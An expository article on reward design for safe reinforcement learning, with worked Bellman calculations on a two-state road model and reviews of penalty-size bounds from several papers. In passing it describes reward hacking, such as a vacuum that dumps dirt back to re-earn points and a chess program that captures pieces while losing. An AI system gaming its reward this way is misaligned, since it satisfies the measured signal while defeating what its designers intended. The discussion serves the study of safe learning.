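# State-conditioned reward design for safe reinforcement learning

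## Rewards, states and safety in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. Engineers have trained robots this way, as well as programs that play Go and video games.

State-conditioned reward design concerns whether an action earns the same reward everywhere or one that depends on the situation. Holding 30 miles an hour is good driving on an empty road but not when a child steps off the kerb, yet a reward for speed alone is the same in both cases. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) similarly describes a self-driving car that may earn a high reward by driving fast and, in doing so, raise its chance of hitting someone. "State-conditioned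 reward" is not a settled term, and authors also refer to state-dependent, context-aware or situation-aware rewards.

### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, which describe the situations the agent (the learning system) can be in, and a set of actions the agent can take. At each time step, the agent observes the state s and picks an action a, and the environment then produces a reward and a next state s′. The next state may depend partly on chance, so the model includes transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s.

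These probabilities can depend only on the present state and action, a condition called the Markov property. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, treats this as a requirement on the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. A single photograph of a road does not meet this requirement, because it does not show how fast anything is moving. In practice, agents often have only a partial description of the state, which OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening of a tutorial on the field, calls an observation.

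Textbook examples contain simple versions of the safety problem. Sutton and Barto describe a can-collecting robot whose battery is either high or low. Searching is the best way to find cans, and it is harmless when the battery is high. When the battery is low, searching may drain it completely, and having to be rescued gives the robot a reward of −3, compared with 1 for each can. *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Note 4* (2018), a set of lecture notes from Berkeley, uses the example of a racing car. Driving fast earns 2 and driving slowly earns 1, but driving fast with a warm engine overheats it, for a reward of −10. The best policy is to drive fast when the engine is cool and slowly when it is warm.

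A two-state road, close kin to both, is small enough to solve by hand:

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | go | 2 | Hazard with probability 0.1, otherwise Clear |
| Clear | slow | 1 | Hazard with probability 0.1, otherwise Clear |
| Hazard | slow | 1 | Clear |
| Hazard | go | 2 | a crash with probability p, otherwise Clear |

An episode is one run from start to finish, and a crash ends it. The crash has no penalty of its own yet, and choosing the size of that penalty is a separate problem.

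A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

On the road, γ is 0.9, so a reward that arrives ten steps later than another counts about a third as much. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the driving never ends. A car that collected a reward of 2 at every step forever would have a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, and no policy on this road can exceed that.

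Because the return depends on chance, the agent maximizes the expected return. The value V of a state is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value is the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and following the policy afterwards. Both satisfy a consistency condition called the Bellman equation. For V, this means that the value of a state equals the expected reward for the next step plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

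Take the policy of a sensible driver, who goes in Clear and slows in Hazard. The Bellman equations are

V(Clear) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(Clear) + 0.1 × V(Hazard)]

V(Hazard) = 1 + 0.9 × V(Clear)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives V(Clear) = 2.09 + 0.891 × V(Clear). So V(Clear) = 2.09/0.109, or about 19.17, and V(Hazard) is about 18.26.

The action values show whether the driver could do better. Slowing in Clear is worth 18.17, exactly one point less than going, since the two actions differ only in their immediate reward. Going in Hazard is worth 2 + 0.9 × (1 − p) × 19.17, or about 19.26 − 17.26p. At p = 0.1 this is 17.53, less than the 18.26 for slowing.

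The table gives a reward of 2 for going in either state, regardless of danger. For any p above about 0.058, the best policy is still to slow down in Hazard, because a crash forfeits about 17 points of future reward. Below that threshold, the best policy is to go. At p = 0.01, going is worth 19.08, and an agent that maximizes its return will accept a 1% risk of a crash for one extra point every time a hazard appears.

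### What a reward can depend on

In OpenAI's general definition, the reward R(s, a, s′) depends on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′. Designers often simplify this to R(s, a) or R(s).

The simplest form, R(s), assigns a number to each state, such as 0 for Clear and −1 for Hazard. In the current road example, going and slowing in Clear lead to the same states with the same probabilities, so the two actions have equal value under any R(s). R(s) therefore cannot be used to encourage the car to drive at a useful speed.

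The reward R(s, a) can be 2 for going in Clear and −3 for going in Hazard, which makes it state-conditioned in the simplest sense. This form allows the reward to depend on the state but does not require it. The rewards in the table above also have the form R(s, a), but they do not vary with the state.

With R(s, a, s′), the designer can make the reward depend on the state that follows the action. Going in Hazard earns 2 if the car gets back to Clear and, say, −10 if it crashes. A negative reward given only when the harm itself occurs is called an outcome penalty.

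The forms are closer relatives than they look. In aimacode's *Exercise 17.6*, from the website of a widely used AI textbook, students convert a problem with R(s, a, s′) into one with R(s, a), and that into one with R(s), keeping the same optimal policies throughout. Averaging over the next states does the first conversion. With p = 0.1, going in Hazard earns 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−10) = 0.8 on average, and a designer who pays a flat 0.8 instead leaves every action value as it was. For the second conversion one can add a way station after each choice, such as "in Hazard, having chosen go", and attach the payment to that. (The discount then needs adjusting, because each old step takes two new ones.)

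An outcome penalty is therefore already equivalent, on average, to a state-conditioned reward of 2 for going in Clear and 0.8 for going in Hazard. A designer who writes the 0.8 by hand must know p beforehand, while one who writes the −10 penalty leaves the agent to discover p by crashing.

All three forms depend only on a single step. The definition in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) allows all three but not rewards that depend on history. A reward that depends on a pattern over several steps, such as three near misses in a row, therefore needs a state that includes the earlier near misses.

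Sutton and Barto argue that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may find a way to capture them even while losing the game. By that standard, a crash penalty is a "what", while the −3 for going in Hazard looks more like a "how". This is a fair objection to the −3, but it isn't decisive, because a designer may object to the risk itself, even when it doesn't end in a crash.

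### Unsafe states and doomed states

To penalize danger, a designer must first identify dangerous states, preferably before the moment of impact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) starts from a set of unsafe states, which the engineer declares to be safety violations, such as a robot colliding with an object or a car driving on the wrong side of the road. It then defines a state as irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Roboticists call such states inevitable collision states. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) applies the idea to aircraft flying among mountains, where a position is irrecoverable if every path the aircraft can fly from it eventually passes through a forbidden state.

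The standard example of a doomed state is a car that can no longer stop in time, and Thomas and colleagues use one to illustrate their definition. According to the British Highway Code figures on the RAC website, a car at 30 mph travels 9 metres before the driver reacts and another 14 metres while braking. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve. The car has not hit anyone yet, but the state is already doomed because even a computer that brakes at once needs 14 metres to stop.

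If the pedestrian is 20 metres away and the car is travelling at 30 mph, a human driver needs 23 metres to stop and hits them, while a computer with no reaction time stops with 6 metres to spare. Whether the state is doomed therefore depends on the delays in the system and the car's speed, as well as on the road. At 70 mph the human driver needs 96 metres, of which 75 are braking, so even the computer could not stop within 50 metres, although either could at 30 mph. A reward based only on the gap would misjudge one of these two cases.

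The definition classes a state as doomed or not, regardless of how severe the collision would be. If the car in the 12-metre case brakes immediately and evenly, it will hit the pedestrian at about 11 mph instead of 30. Braking in a doomed state can therefore greatly reduce the harm, but a reward that treats all collisions alike gives the agent no incentive to brake.

Engineers can usually list the unsafe states, but listing the doomed ones would require knowing how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues do not require that list. They assume instead that a violation follows within some fixed number of steps after the agent enters a doomed state. For a car, the stopping time determines how many steps ahead the agent must check. Human drivers have a similar rule in *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, a chapter of the Highway Code, which is to drive at a speed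 that lets them "stop well within the distance you can see to be clear". In effect, the rule is to stay out of doomed states, including those created by obstacles not yet in view.

On the two-state road, a crash is the only unsafe state. Hazard is dangerous but not doomed, since slowing down always leads back to Clear. A finer model would include a doomed state between the decision to go and the impact. Thomas and colleagues define this category for systems without randomness. When outcomes are random, the category is less clear-cut, and we have to consider how likely harm is from a given state.

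### Safe on average, at every step, and while learning

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a common mistake to treat safety as a single concept, and lists six notions of safety in a table. Two distinctions among these notions matter most for rewards.

Safety can be required on average or at every step. Let a cost, a signal kept apart from the reward, be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. A limit on average requires the expected total cost of a journey to stay within d, while a state-wise limit requires the cost of every transition to stay within a threshold w. Suppose a car on the two-state road always goes, the probability p of a crash each time it goes in Hazard is 0.001, and a journey lasts 100 steps. The car meets about nine hazards on the way, so roughly 0.9 percent of journeys end in a crash, and the policy satisfies a limit of one crash per hundred journeys.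 A journey that ends in a crash has a cost of 1, a hundred times the limit, but the policy still complies because the limit applies to the average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states explicitly that its definition of safety bounds the expected cost and not the cost of each trajectory. A state-wise limit of zero would forbid going in Hazard, however small p was.

Zhao and colleagues argue that many real constraints are state-wise. A robot holding a glass may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface, and a good average does not make up for a dropped glass. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about collisions, where one violation can be catastrophic. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that limiting the expected total does not ensure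 that each action is safe when the agent takes it. The argument is convincing for dropped glasses and collisions with pedestrians, but no policy can satisfy a strict zero limit in a state where every action carries a tiny chance of harm.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a guarantee between the two, in which the agent must stay inside a safe set of states for the whole journey with probability at least 1 − δ. On the two-state road, this matches a limit on expected crashes because a car can crash only once per journey. The probability guarantee and the limit on expected harm differ when harm can repeat. Ten scrapes in a thousand deliveries give the same average whether they happen on ten deliveries or all on one, but the share of deliveries with any scrape is 1 percent if they happen on ten and 0.1 percent if they happen on one.

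The other distinction is when the safety limit applies. What Zhao and colleagues call safety after convergence means that the final policy respects the limit, regardless of what happened during training. Safety during training means that every intermediate policy respects it too. An agent that starts without an estimate of p can learn it by going in Hazard, but if p is 0.5 it will crash on about half its attempts. Those crashes use only computing time in a simulator but are unacceptable on a street, and the methods for avoiding them all need some prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that confine the agent to policies already known to be safe, and others that start with one safe policy and expand the set only as evidence accumulates. Both explore less than an unconstrained learner would. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* lists the typical assumptions, including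 known or stable dynamics and an initial safe controller.

The two distinctions are independent, so "safe during training" can mean different things. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it means that every policy the agent executes while learning keeps its *expected* cost under the limit, and the theorem guarantees this only with high probability. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a system could meet this standard and still crash during training.

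A guarantee may also stop holding after deployment. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the usual approaches assume the safety limits stay valid, an assumption that fails when conditions shift. For example, a value of p measured on dry asphalt is wrong on ice, where the Highway Code recommends a gap to the vehicle in front of up to ten times the usual two seconds.

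## When the reward itself must depend on the state

A short argument seems to prove that a safe reward has to depend on the state. On the two-state road, the right action is to go in Clear and to slow in Hazard. A trained agent maximizes its return, so in each state it picks the action with the higher action value, Q(s, a). The designer therefore needs

Q(Clear, go) > Q(Clear, slow)

Q(Hazard, slow) > Q(Hazard, go)

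Going must rank above slowing in some states and below it in others. A fixed reward of 2 for going and 1 for slowing always ranks going higher, so on this argument the reward must depend on the state.

An agent can act differently in two states even when the reward is the same in both, because action values also depend on the consequences of an action. With a crash probability p of 0.1, for example, the agent slows in Hazard. Going gains it one point, but the risk of a crash reduces its future return by 1.73 points.

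The premises support only a weaker conclusion. Either the reward or the consequences must differ between states, and a designer who relies on the consequences needs an agent that can learn them. (Both versions assume that the present state contains whatever makes the difference, which is not always true.)

### Outcome penalties and situation charges

A designer can penalise harmful outcomes, or penalise risky behaviour in a dangerous state whether or not harm follows. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found both approaches in published work on driving. The simplest safety term is a fixed negative reward for a collision and zero otherwise. Penalties for risky behaviour often use time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or course. The car receives a penalty whenever this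 time falls below a threshold. If the penalty is the inverse of the time, it is twice as large at half a second as at one second.

Abouelazm and colleagues object that a collision-only penalty gives a drive full of near misses the same score as a calm one. This is true of a single drive, but over many drives the reckless policy crashes more often and receives more penalties. The objection is therefore more about how quickly the agent learns than about what it would eventually learn.

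Sutton and Barto's advice to reward what is wanted, and not how to achieve it, favours the outcome penalty. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the same advice in the chapter *Intelligent Agents*. In their example, a vacuum cleaner that scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up can maximize its score by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it again. They suggest awarding a point for each clean square at each time step instead. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) report that Sutton and Barto would put knowledge about good behaviour into the agent's initial policy or value estimates. Knox and colleagues accept exceptions to this advice only where the designer can justify them.

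Knox and colleagues give the example of a penalty for changing lanes. Staying in lane is usually good driving, but the penalty also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. A charge for going in Hazard has a similar weakness, because it reflects the designer's estimate of the risk and doesn't change when the risk does. If the crash probability p is 0.01 and the crash penalty is 100, a charge of 1 equals the expected crash penalty. If better brakes cut p to 0.0001, the expected penalty falls to 0.01, and an agent that faces only the crash penalty will go once it learns the new p. An agent that faces the charge still loses 1 for going, so it keeps slowing down even though the danger has almost disappeared.

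The advice still allows rewards that depend on the state. A reward for clean squares, for example, depends on the state of the floor. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a collision penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed. This penalty also depends on the state, but it still measures only an outcome. A penalty needs justification when it applies to behaviour that has not yet done any harm.

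### Harm too rare or too late to learn from

A crash penalty of 100 that applies one time in a hundred is much harder to learn from than a penalty of 1 that applies every time. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (2023) illustrates this with a speeding car that may fail on any of 50 steps, with a penalty of 100 for each failure. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the total rewards cluster more tightly around the usual result as failures become rarer. The expected share of runs with no failure is about 8 percent when the failure probability is 5 percent per step, 60 percent when it is 1 percent, and 78 percent when it is 0.5 percent. At 1 percent, an agent is therefore more likely than not to complete all 50 steps without seeing a failure, whereas a penalty of 1 on every step would give it evidence from the first step.

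Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, analyze how the rarity of safety-critical events affects training. A neural network learns by estimating, from a sample of experience, which way to adjust its parameters. Suppose only a fraction ρ of the experience is safety-critical and the rest contributes nothing to the estimate on average. The rest still adds random noise, and under a simplifying assumption, removing that noise would reduce the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one event in a million is safety-critical, that factor is at least a million. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles.

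This is a strong argument against waiting for crashes, but it does not by itself require a new reward. One remedy Liu and Feng propose is to train only on the critical events, including near misses, which could be done with an ordinary outcome penalty.

Rare harm can also recur after an agent has learned to avoid it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) studies this in deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate action values from a store of past experience. Once the agent avoids crashes, new experience pushes the old crashes out of the store, the network forgets them, and the policy can drift back towards them. Large penalties do not help, because they leave the store with the crashes. *Trial without Error* (2017) reports that even after an agent had mastered the video game Pong, its probability of taking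 a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3. Lipton and colleagues add a penalty that depends on the state. A second network, with its own permanent memory of dangerous states, predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a few steps, and the penalty is proportional to that prediction.

Even this requires some catastrophes to learn from. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025) considers fatal states that end an episode without giving the agent any feedback. Its method is given a few example sequences of dangerous behaviour and penalises the agent when its last few observations resemble them.

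Other harm is certain but slow. The motors of a walking robot heat up over tens of minutes, whereas a training episode lasts seconds, so a penalty for overheating would hardly ever fall due. Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, charge the robot for heating a motor that is already hot. The charge on each motor is the amount by which its rate of heating exceeds

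0.35 × (60 − T)

where T is its temperature in degrees Celsius, held between 55 and 65 for the calculation. A motor at 55 degrees may warm up a little for free. At 60 any further heating costs something, and above 60 the motor must cool to escape the charge. Carrying 3 kg, a robot trained without this term overheated after about 7 minutes, and one trained with it walked for over 27.

*From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem without giving the policy or the reward a current temperature. The method calculates where each motor's temperature would settle if the robot kept walking as it is, and penalizes the highest forecast. The forecast responds to a change in heating much faster than the motor's actual temperature does. An extra 10 watts of heating raises a motor's temperature by about half a degree in 20 seconds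 but raises its final temperature by about twenty degrees. With a 5 kg load, the robot walked for 174 minutes until the battery ran down, compared with 19 minutes for a policy without the thermal reward. The two pairs of times come from different robots and loads, so they do not rank the methods. They do show that the reward should penalize delayed harm early, and that this penalty need not depend on how close the danger already is. Ségas and colleagues also point out a drawback of conditioning on temperature. The same gait heats a cold motor quickly and a hot one hardly at all, so the reward reflects the temperature at which the episode began as well as the quality of the gait.

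### Conditional rules and harm outside the simulation

Driving at 30 mph is illegal on a street with a 20 mph limit and legal on a physically identical street with a 30 mph limit. Unless the simulation includes police enforcement, the agent experiences no consequences from which it could learn the difference. Abouelazm and colleagues treat traffic rules separately from safety because the law may change with the situation. Knox and colleagues note that values and driving culture also vary by region, and that a designer could either write several rewards or include the region in the agent's observations and write one. A state-conditioned reward does not conflict with the textbook advice here, because obeying the rule is part of what the designer wants.

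*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) applies a conditional rule to a language model that offers emotional support. When a user's state is high-risk, the model receives a positive reward for a reply that follows a safety strategy and a penalty for any other reply. This penalty does not apply in other states. In theory, raising the penalty without limit drives the probability of an unsafe reply to zero. The paper presents this as motivation, not a guarantee, because real penalties are finite and training includes some random choices. After training, the safe strategies had the higher value in 90.8 percent of high-risk samples.

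The remaining case is harm that never happens in training. Suppose a simulator of the two-state road leaves out crashes, so p is zero. Going and slowing then have the same consequences in Hazard as well as in Clear, and an outcome penalty never applies. The original argument is valid for this simulator, and only a reward that differs between the states can teach the car to slow down.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practises interviews with simulated patients. A simulated patient comes to no harm if the model overlooks a warning sign, so the reward includes a penalty of 2.0 for missing a safety red flag and 1.5 for underrating the severity of a case. In robotics, *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) penalizes the speed of a robot's foot around the moment it touches the ground, to prevent gear wear and noise. This term does not penalize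 the same speed in mid-swing.

Designers can sometimes add the missing harm to the simulator instead, as Qian and colleagues did with a thermal model of the whole robot. This is harder when the simulator is learned from data. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) reports on simulators built from 10,000 rows of recordings that contained no falls. At most 0.2 percent of 512 simulated episodes ended in a fall, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes when run in a physics engine. A penalty for falling could have had little effect on these policies' training. A penalty for leaning too far would at least have applied more often, but it would have depended on the simulator modeling the lean accurately, and the failed policies had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than the original developers' policy.

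### A charge in every state or in Hazard alone

In the road example with p = 0.01 and no crash penalty, the agent goes in both states. A designer who wants it to slow in Hazard can subtract an amount c from the reward for going.

If the charge applies only in Hazard, a sensible driver never incurs it, so V(Clear) remains 19.17. In Hazard, slowing is worth 18.26 and going is worth 19.08 − c, so any charge above about 0.83 makes slowing the better choice, with no upper limit on this road.

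If the charge applies in every state, it must stay below 1, or the car will slow down in Clear too. It also makes all driving less valuable:

V(Clear) = (2.09 − c)/0.109

At c = 0.83 this is about 11.6, down from 19.17. The car now has less to lose in a crash, so the 1 percent risk lowers its expected return by only 0.10 points. Going in Hazard still earns 0.17 more than slowing, so the agent goes. It slows down only when the charge reaches about 0.90, which leaves a narrow range between 0.90 and 1.00.

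The same calculation for other crash probabilities gives:

| p | Charge on go in every state | Charge on go in Hazard only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.23 to 1.00 | above 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 to 1.00 | above 0.83 |
| 0.001 | 0.991 to 1.00 | above 0.98 |
| 0 | none works | above 1.00 |

When crashes are frequent, a uniform charge works well enough, because the consequences of crashing provide most of the deterrent. At p = 0.001, the designer would have to set the uniform charge to within a hundredth of a point without knowing p exactly. The Hazard-only charge doesn't require that precision, since any value from 1 upwards works in every row.

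### Defining and detecting danger

The Hazard-only penalty requires someone to label states as Hazard. In traffic, this means choosing a measurement and a threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision over distance between vehicles, because a small gap is not necessarily critical, whereas a very short time to collision requires an immediate response. Liu and Feng add that even a recording of a crash is not all dangerous, since it may show ordinary driving until another road user does something unexpected.

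A danger zone that is too small contains only states from which catastrophe is already inevitable. Lipton and colleagues found that their penalty seemed not to help in that case, because the agent first met it too late. They also prove that the penalty reduces return only slightly if the best policy rarely enters the danger zone, and that the loss from an imperfectly learned detector shrinks with more training examples. Neither result helps a designer who has drawn the zone in the wrong place. The condition that visits are rare can also fail. On the two-state road, even the sensible driver cannot avoid spending one step in eleven in Hazard.

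Drawing the zone too widely makes the agent too cautious. Sanchez and colleagues produced behaviour they compare to an anxiety disorder by changing the threshold at which their fear signal switches on. They also warn that an agent that avoids anything resembling a remembered danger may keep away from all other vehicles, when the aim is to drive safely among them.

The detector needs to be more accurate if the agent also relies on it to tell Clear from Hazard. Suppose that during training it flags only half of all hazards and wrongly flags a tenth of clear stretches, at random, and that the agent receives a penalty c for going whenever there is a flag. If the agent can tell the two states apart by itself, the errors average out. With p = 0.01, any penalty between about 1.7 and 10 still teaches it to go in Clear and slow in Hazard, a far wider range than the uniform penalty allows. But if the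 agent sees the road only through the same detector, missed hazards look like clear road to it, and it will go through half of all hazards however large the penalty is.

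## How large a penalty for unsafe states must be

On the two-state road, a designer who prefers an outcome penalty can leave the reward for going at 2 and subtract a penalty P whenever the car crashes. Slowing in Hazard is still worth 1 + 0.9V, where V is the value of Clear, about 19.17, but going is now worth

2 − pP + 0.9 × (1 − p) × V

Slowing is therefore the better choice when p × (P + 0.9V) is greater than 1, which means

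P > 1/p − 0.9V

The term 0.9V, about 17.3, is the future reward that the car loses in a crash even without a penalty. For the car to slow down, the penalty must exceed about 2.7 at p = 0.05 and about 83 at p = 0.01. At p = 0.1 the threshold is −7.3, so the car would slow down even if each crash earned it a bonus of 7.

Rarer harm needs a larger penalty because the agent gets the extra point every time it goes but receives the penalty only in a fraction p of cases. For small p the threshold is close to 1/p; for example, it is about 983 at p = 0.001. This makes the penalty hard to set for rare crashes, because the threshold is most sensitive to p when the designer has the least data to estimate it.

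The threshold also depends on rewards unrelated to safety. Adding 1 to every reward on the road raises V by 10 and lowers the threshold by 9, so at p = 0.05 the car no longer needs a penalty. Subtracting 2 from every reward instead, so that going earns 0 and slowing earns −1, makes V slightly negative. The threshold at p = 0.1 is then 10.7, because a crash now spares the car future negative rewards. Simulated robots often receive a constant "alive bonus" for each step they stay upright. Thomas and colleagues removed it from their test tasks so that the task reward would not already contain the safety objective.

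### Harm that follows several steps after the mistake

On the road, a crash follows immediately from going. When a car enters a doomed state, the collision may be many steps away, so discounting reduces the penalty's weight in the decision that caused it. Thomas and colleagues work out how large the penalty must be in a system without randomness. Suppose every reward lies between r_min and r_max, and failure follows at most H steps after an unsafe action. After failure, the agent receives a penalty of C at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on arrival.

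The best an unsafe action can do is earn r_max for H steps and then pay C for ever:

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − C × γ^H] / (1 − γ)

The worst a safe action can do, if the agent stays safe afterwards, is earn r_min for ever, or r_min/(1 − γ). Requiring the first to be smaller than the second gives

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With the road's rewards of 1 to 2 and γ = 0.9, C must exceed 0.87 for H = 10 and 21.6 for H = 30, equivalent to one-time penalties of 8.7 and 216. The longer delay requires a larger penalty because discounting reduces a penalty 30 steps away to 4 percent of its value. At γ = 0.99, future rewards count for more and the bound is negative for both delays, so losing a reward of at least 1 per step is enough to deter the agent without any added penalty.

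Thomas and colleagues built this formula into a learning algorithm that recalculates C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. The agent practises inside a learned model of the system, looking 10 steps ahead. On four simulated walking and running robots, the algorithm matched or beat several methods that learn without such a model, with far fewer safety violations. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the same comparison to learning from recorded data, where it caps the estimated value of unsafe actions.

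A designer wants the agent to avoid failure and to do its task as well as safety allows. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) call a value function safe if every policy that is optimal for it avoids failure wherever possible and performs the task best among the policies that avoid it. They prove that some finite penalty is large enough to achieve this if the system is deterministic and there is an upper limit on the time to failure from states where failure is unavoidable. Any larger penalty also works, because a policy that never fails never incurs it.

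The minimum penalty derived by Massiani and colleagues also grows exponentially with the time to failure. In one of their examples, a robot loses 1 per unit of time on a shelf until it reaches the far end, and gains 1 per unit of time while falling off. This reward deliberately encourages falling, so only a penalty for hitting the floor keeps the robot on the shelf. With their settings, the formula gives a minimum penalty of about 4.4 when the fall takes 1 unit of time, 39 when it takes 3 and 295 when it takes 5. They advise penalizing the earlier of two causally linked failures, and a penalty of 2 for leaving the shelf would be enough in all three cases. This is a good reason to penalize the agent as it enters a state from which failure is unavoidable, though the designer then has to know where those states begin.

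The task reward can also raise the minimum penalty. Massiani and colleagues computed penalties for a simplified satellite that must neither hit the planet nor drift out of radio range. When the reward was 1 at the target orbit and 0 elsewhere, any positive penalty was enough. When the reward was 1 near the right altitude at any speed, the required penalty was 111, because the satellite could also collect that reward in states where failure was already unavoidable. A third reward included deductions for high speed and thruster use, which lowered the reward in some safe states, and the required penalty was 136. A designer who adds terms that seem helpful to a reward may therefore have to raise the penalty too.

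### When outcomes are random

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random systems, without testing it. An action now counts as unsafe if even the best later behaviour leaves a probability of failure of at least x, and such an action must lead to failure within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound on C divides by

qγ^H − x

The argument holds only if this quantity is positive, but according to the same appendix, q cannot exceed x, which makes the quantity always negative. The problem is not just algebraic, because no fixed penalty reliably separates an action with risk just below x from one with risk just above it when the riskier action earns more reward.

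The bound works when there is a gap between the risks. On the two-state road, slowing in Hazard has no risk and going has risk p, so x can be set close to zero and q to p. The bound then gives a crash penalty of about 982 at p = 0.01, twelve times the exact threshold. The penalty is this large because the bound assumes that the safe car earns only 1 per step from then on and that the reckless one earns 2.

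Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, take a different route to a general penalty, for tasks that end when the agent reaches either a goal or an unsafe state. They do not discount rewards, and they call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as small as possible from every starting state. The penalty depends on two properties of the environment:

- The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps to an end state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to finish.
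- The controllability, K here, compares two policies by the largest difference, over starting states, in their probability of ending safely. K is the smallest such difference for any pair of policies.

The Minmax penalty is the lower of R_min and (R_min − R_max) × D/K, where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards, D reflects task length, and K measures controllability. The penalty must be larger when the task is long, because the agent can gain or lose more reward before it ends, and when controllability is low, because the agent's choices then change the risk only slightly.

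In their chain-walk example, an agent receives a reward of −1 per step. From the start, one action leads towards the goal, two steps away, and the other leads straight to an unsafe state. If transitions are deterministic and entering the unsafe state also gives −1, the agent does better by failing, because reaching the goal gives a total of −2. With D = 2, K = 1 and a highest reward of 0, the Minmax penalty is −2, and any larger penalty makes reaching the goal the better choice.

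Nangue Tasse and colleagues state a theorem with two halves. Any penalty heavier than the Minmax value makes the best policy safe, and any lighter one makes it unsafe, whatever the task rewards. The second half is false, and their own example is enough to refute it. Suppose each move in the chain goes wrong with probability 0.25. The action aimed at the goal now ends in the unsafe state a quarter of the time, and the other action three quarters of the time. If the unsafe state costs x, their values are

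−0.25x − 1.75 and −0.75x − 0.58

The safer action is better once the penalty x exceeds 2.33. The Minmax formula gives D = 2 and K = 0.5, for a penalty of 4, so a penalty of 3 works even though it is below the supposed minimum. The paper also reports that penalties based on controllability alone, which are smaller than the Minmax penalty, gave safe policies when the randomness was close to its maximum.

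Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2024) later weakened the claim in a poster also titled *ROSARL*. The poster defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest that works regardless of the task rewards, so a smaller penalty may be enough for a particular task. Diameter and controllability now give only a lower and an upper bound on the Minmax penalty, and computing it accurately is NP-hard, which means that no known method does so efficiently in every case.

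The definition of controllability has a problem too. Any two different policies that are equally safe make K zero, and the formula then gives no answer. On the two-state road, for example, going and slowing in Clear are equally safe. The natural repair is to compare only policies that differ in safety. If one also treats the discount as a 10 percent chance that the drive ends safely after each step, D is 10 and K is about 0.017 at p = 0.01. The bounds can then be compared with the exact threshold on the road:

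| p | Exact threshold | Bound from Thomas and colleagues | Minmax penalty, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.7 | 182 | 121 |
| 0.01 | 83 | 982 | 580 |
| 0.001 | 983 | 9,982 | 5,743 |

Both general formulas give penalties that work here, but they are 6 to 67 times larger than necessary.

### Learning the penalty during training

Computing D and K would require knowing how every policy behaves, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty from quantities the agent already learns. The algorithm records the lowest and highest rewards and state-value estimates so far. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the usual reward with the lowest value estimate minus the highest, or with the lowest recorded reward if that is lower. The estimate treats controllability as 1. In a random environment, accidental failures lower the value estimates, which widens the gap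 between the lowest and highest and increases the penalty for the next failure.

The learned penalty was first tested in Lava Gridworld, where an agent earns 1 for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 per step and must avoid a lava square. A random action replaced the agent's choice 25 percent of the time. Over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes, the learned penalty was compared with fixed ones between 0 and −5. Small fixed penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. With more random actions, the agent learned a larger penalty but also failed more often, because it starts next to the lava.

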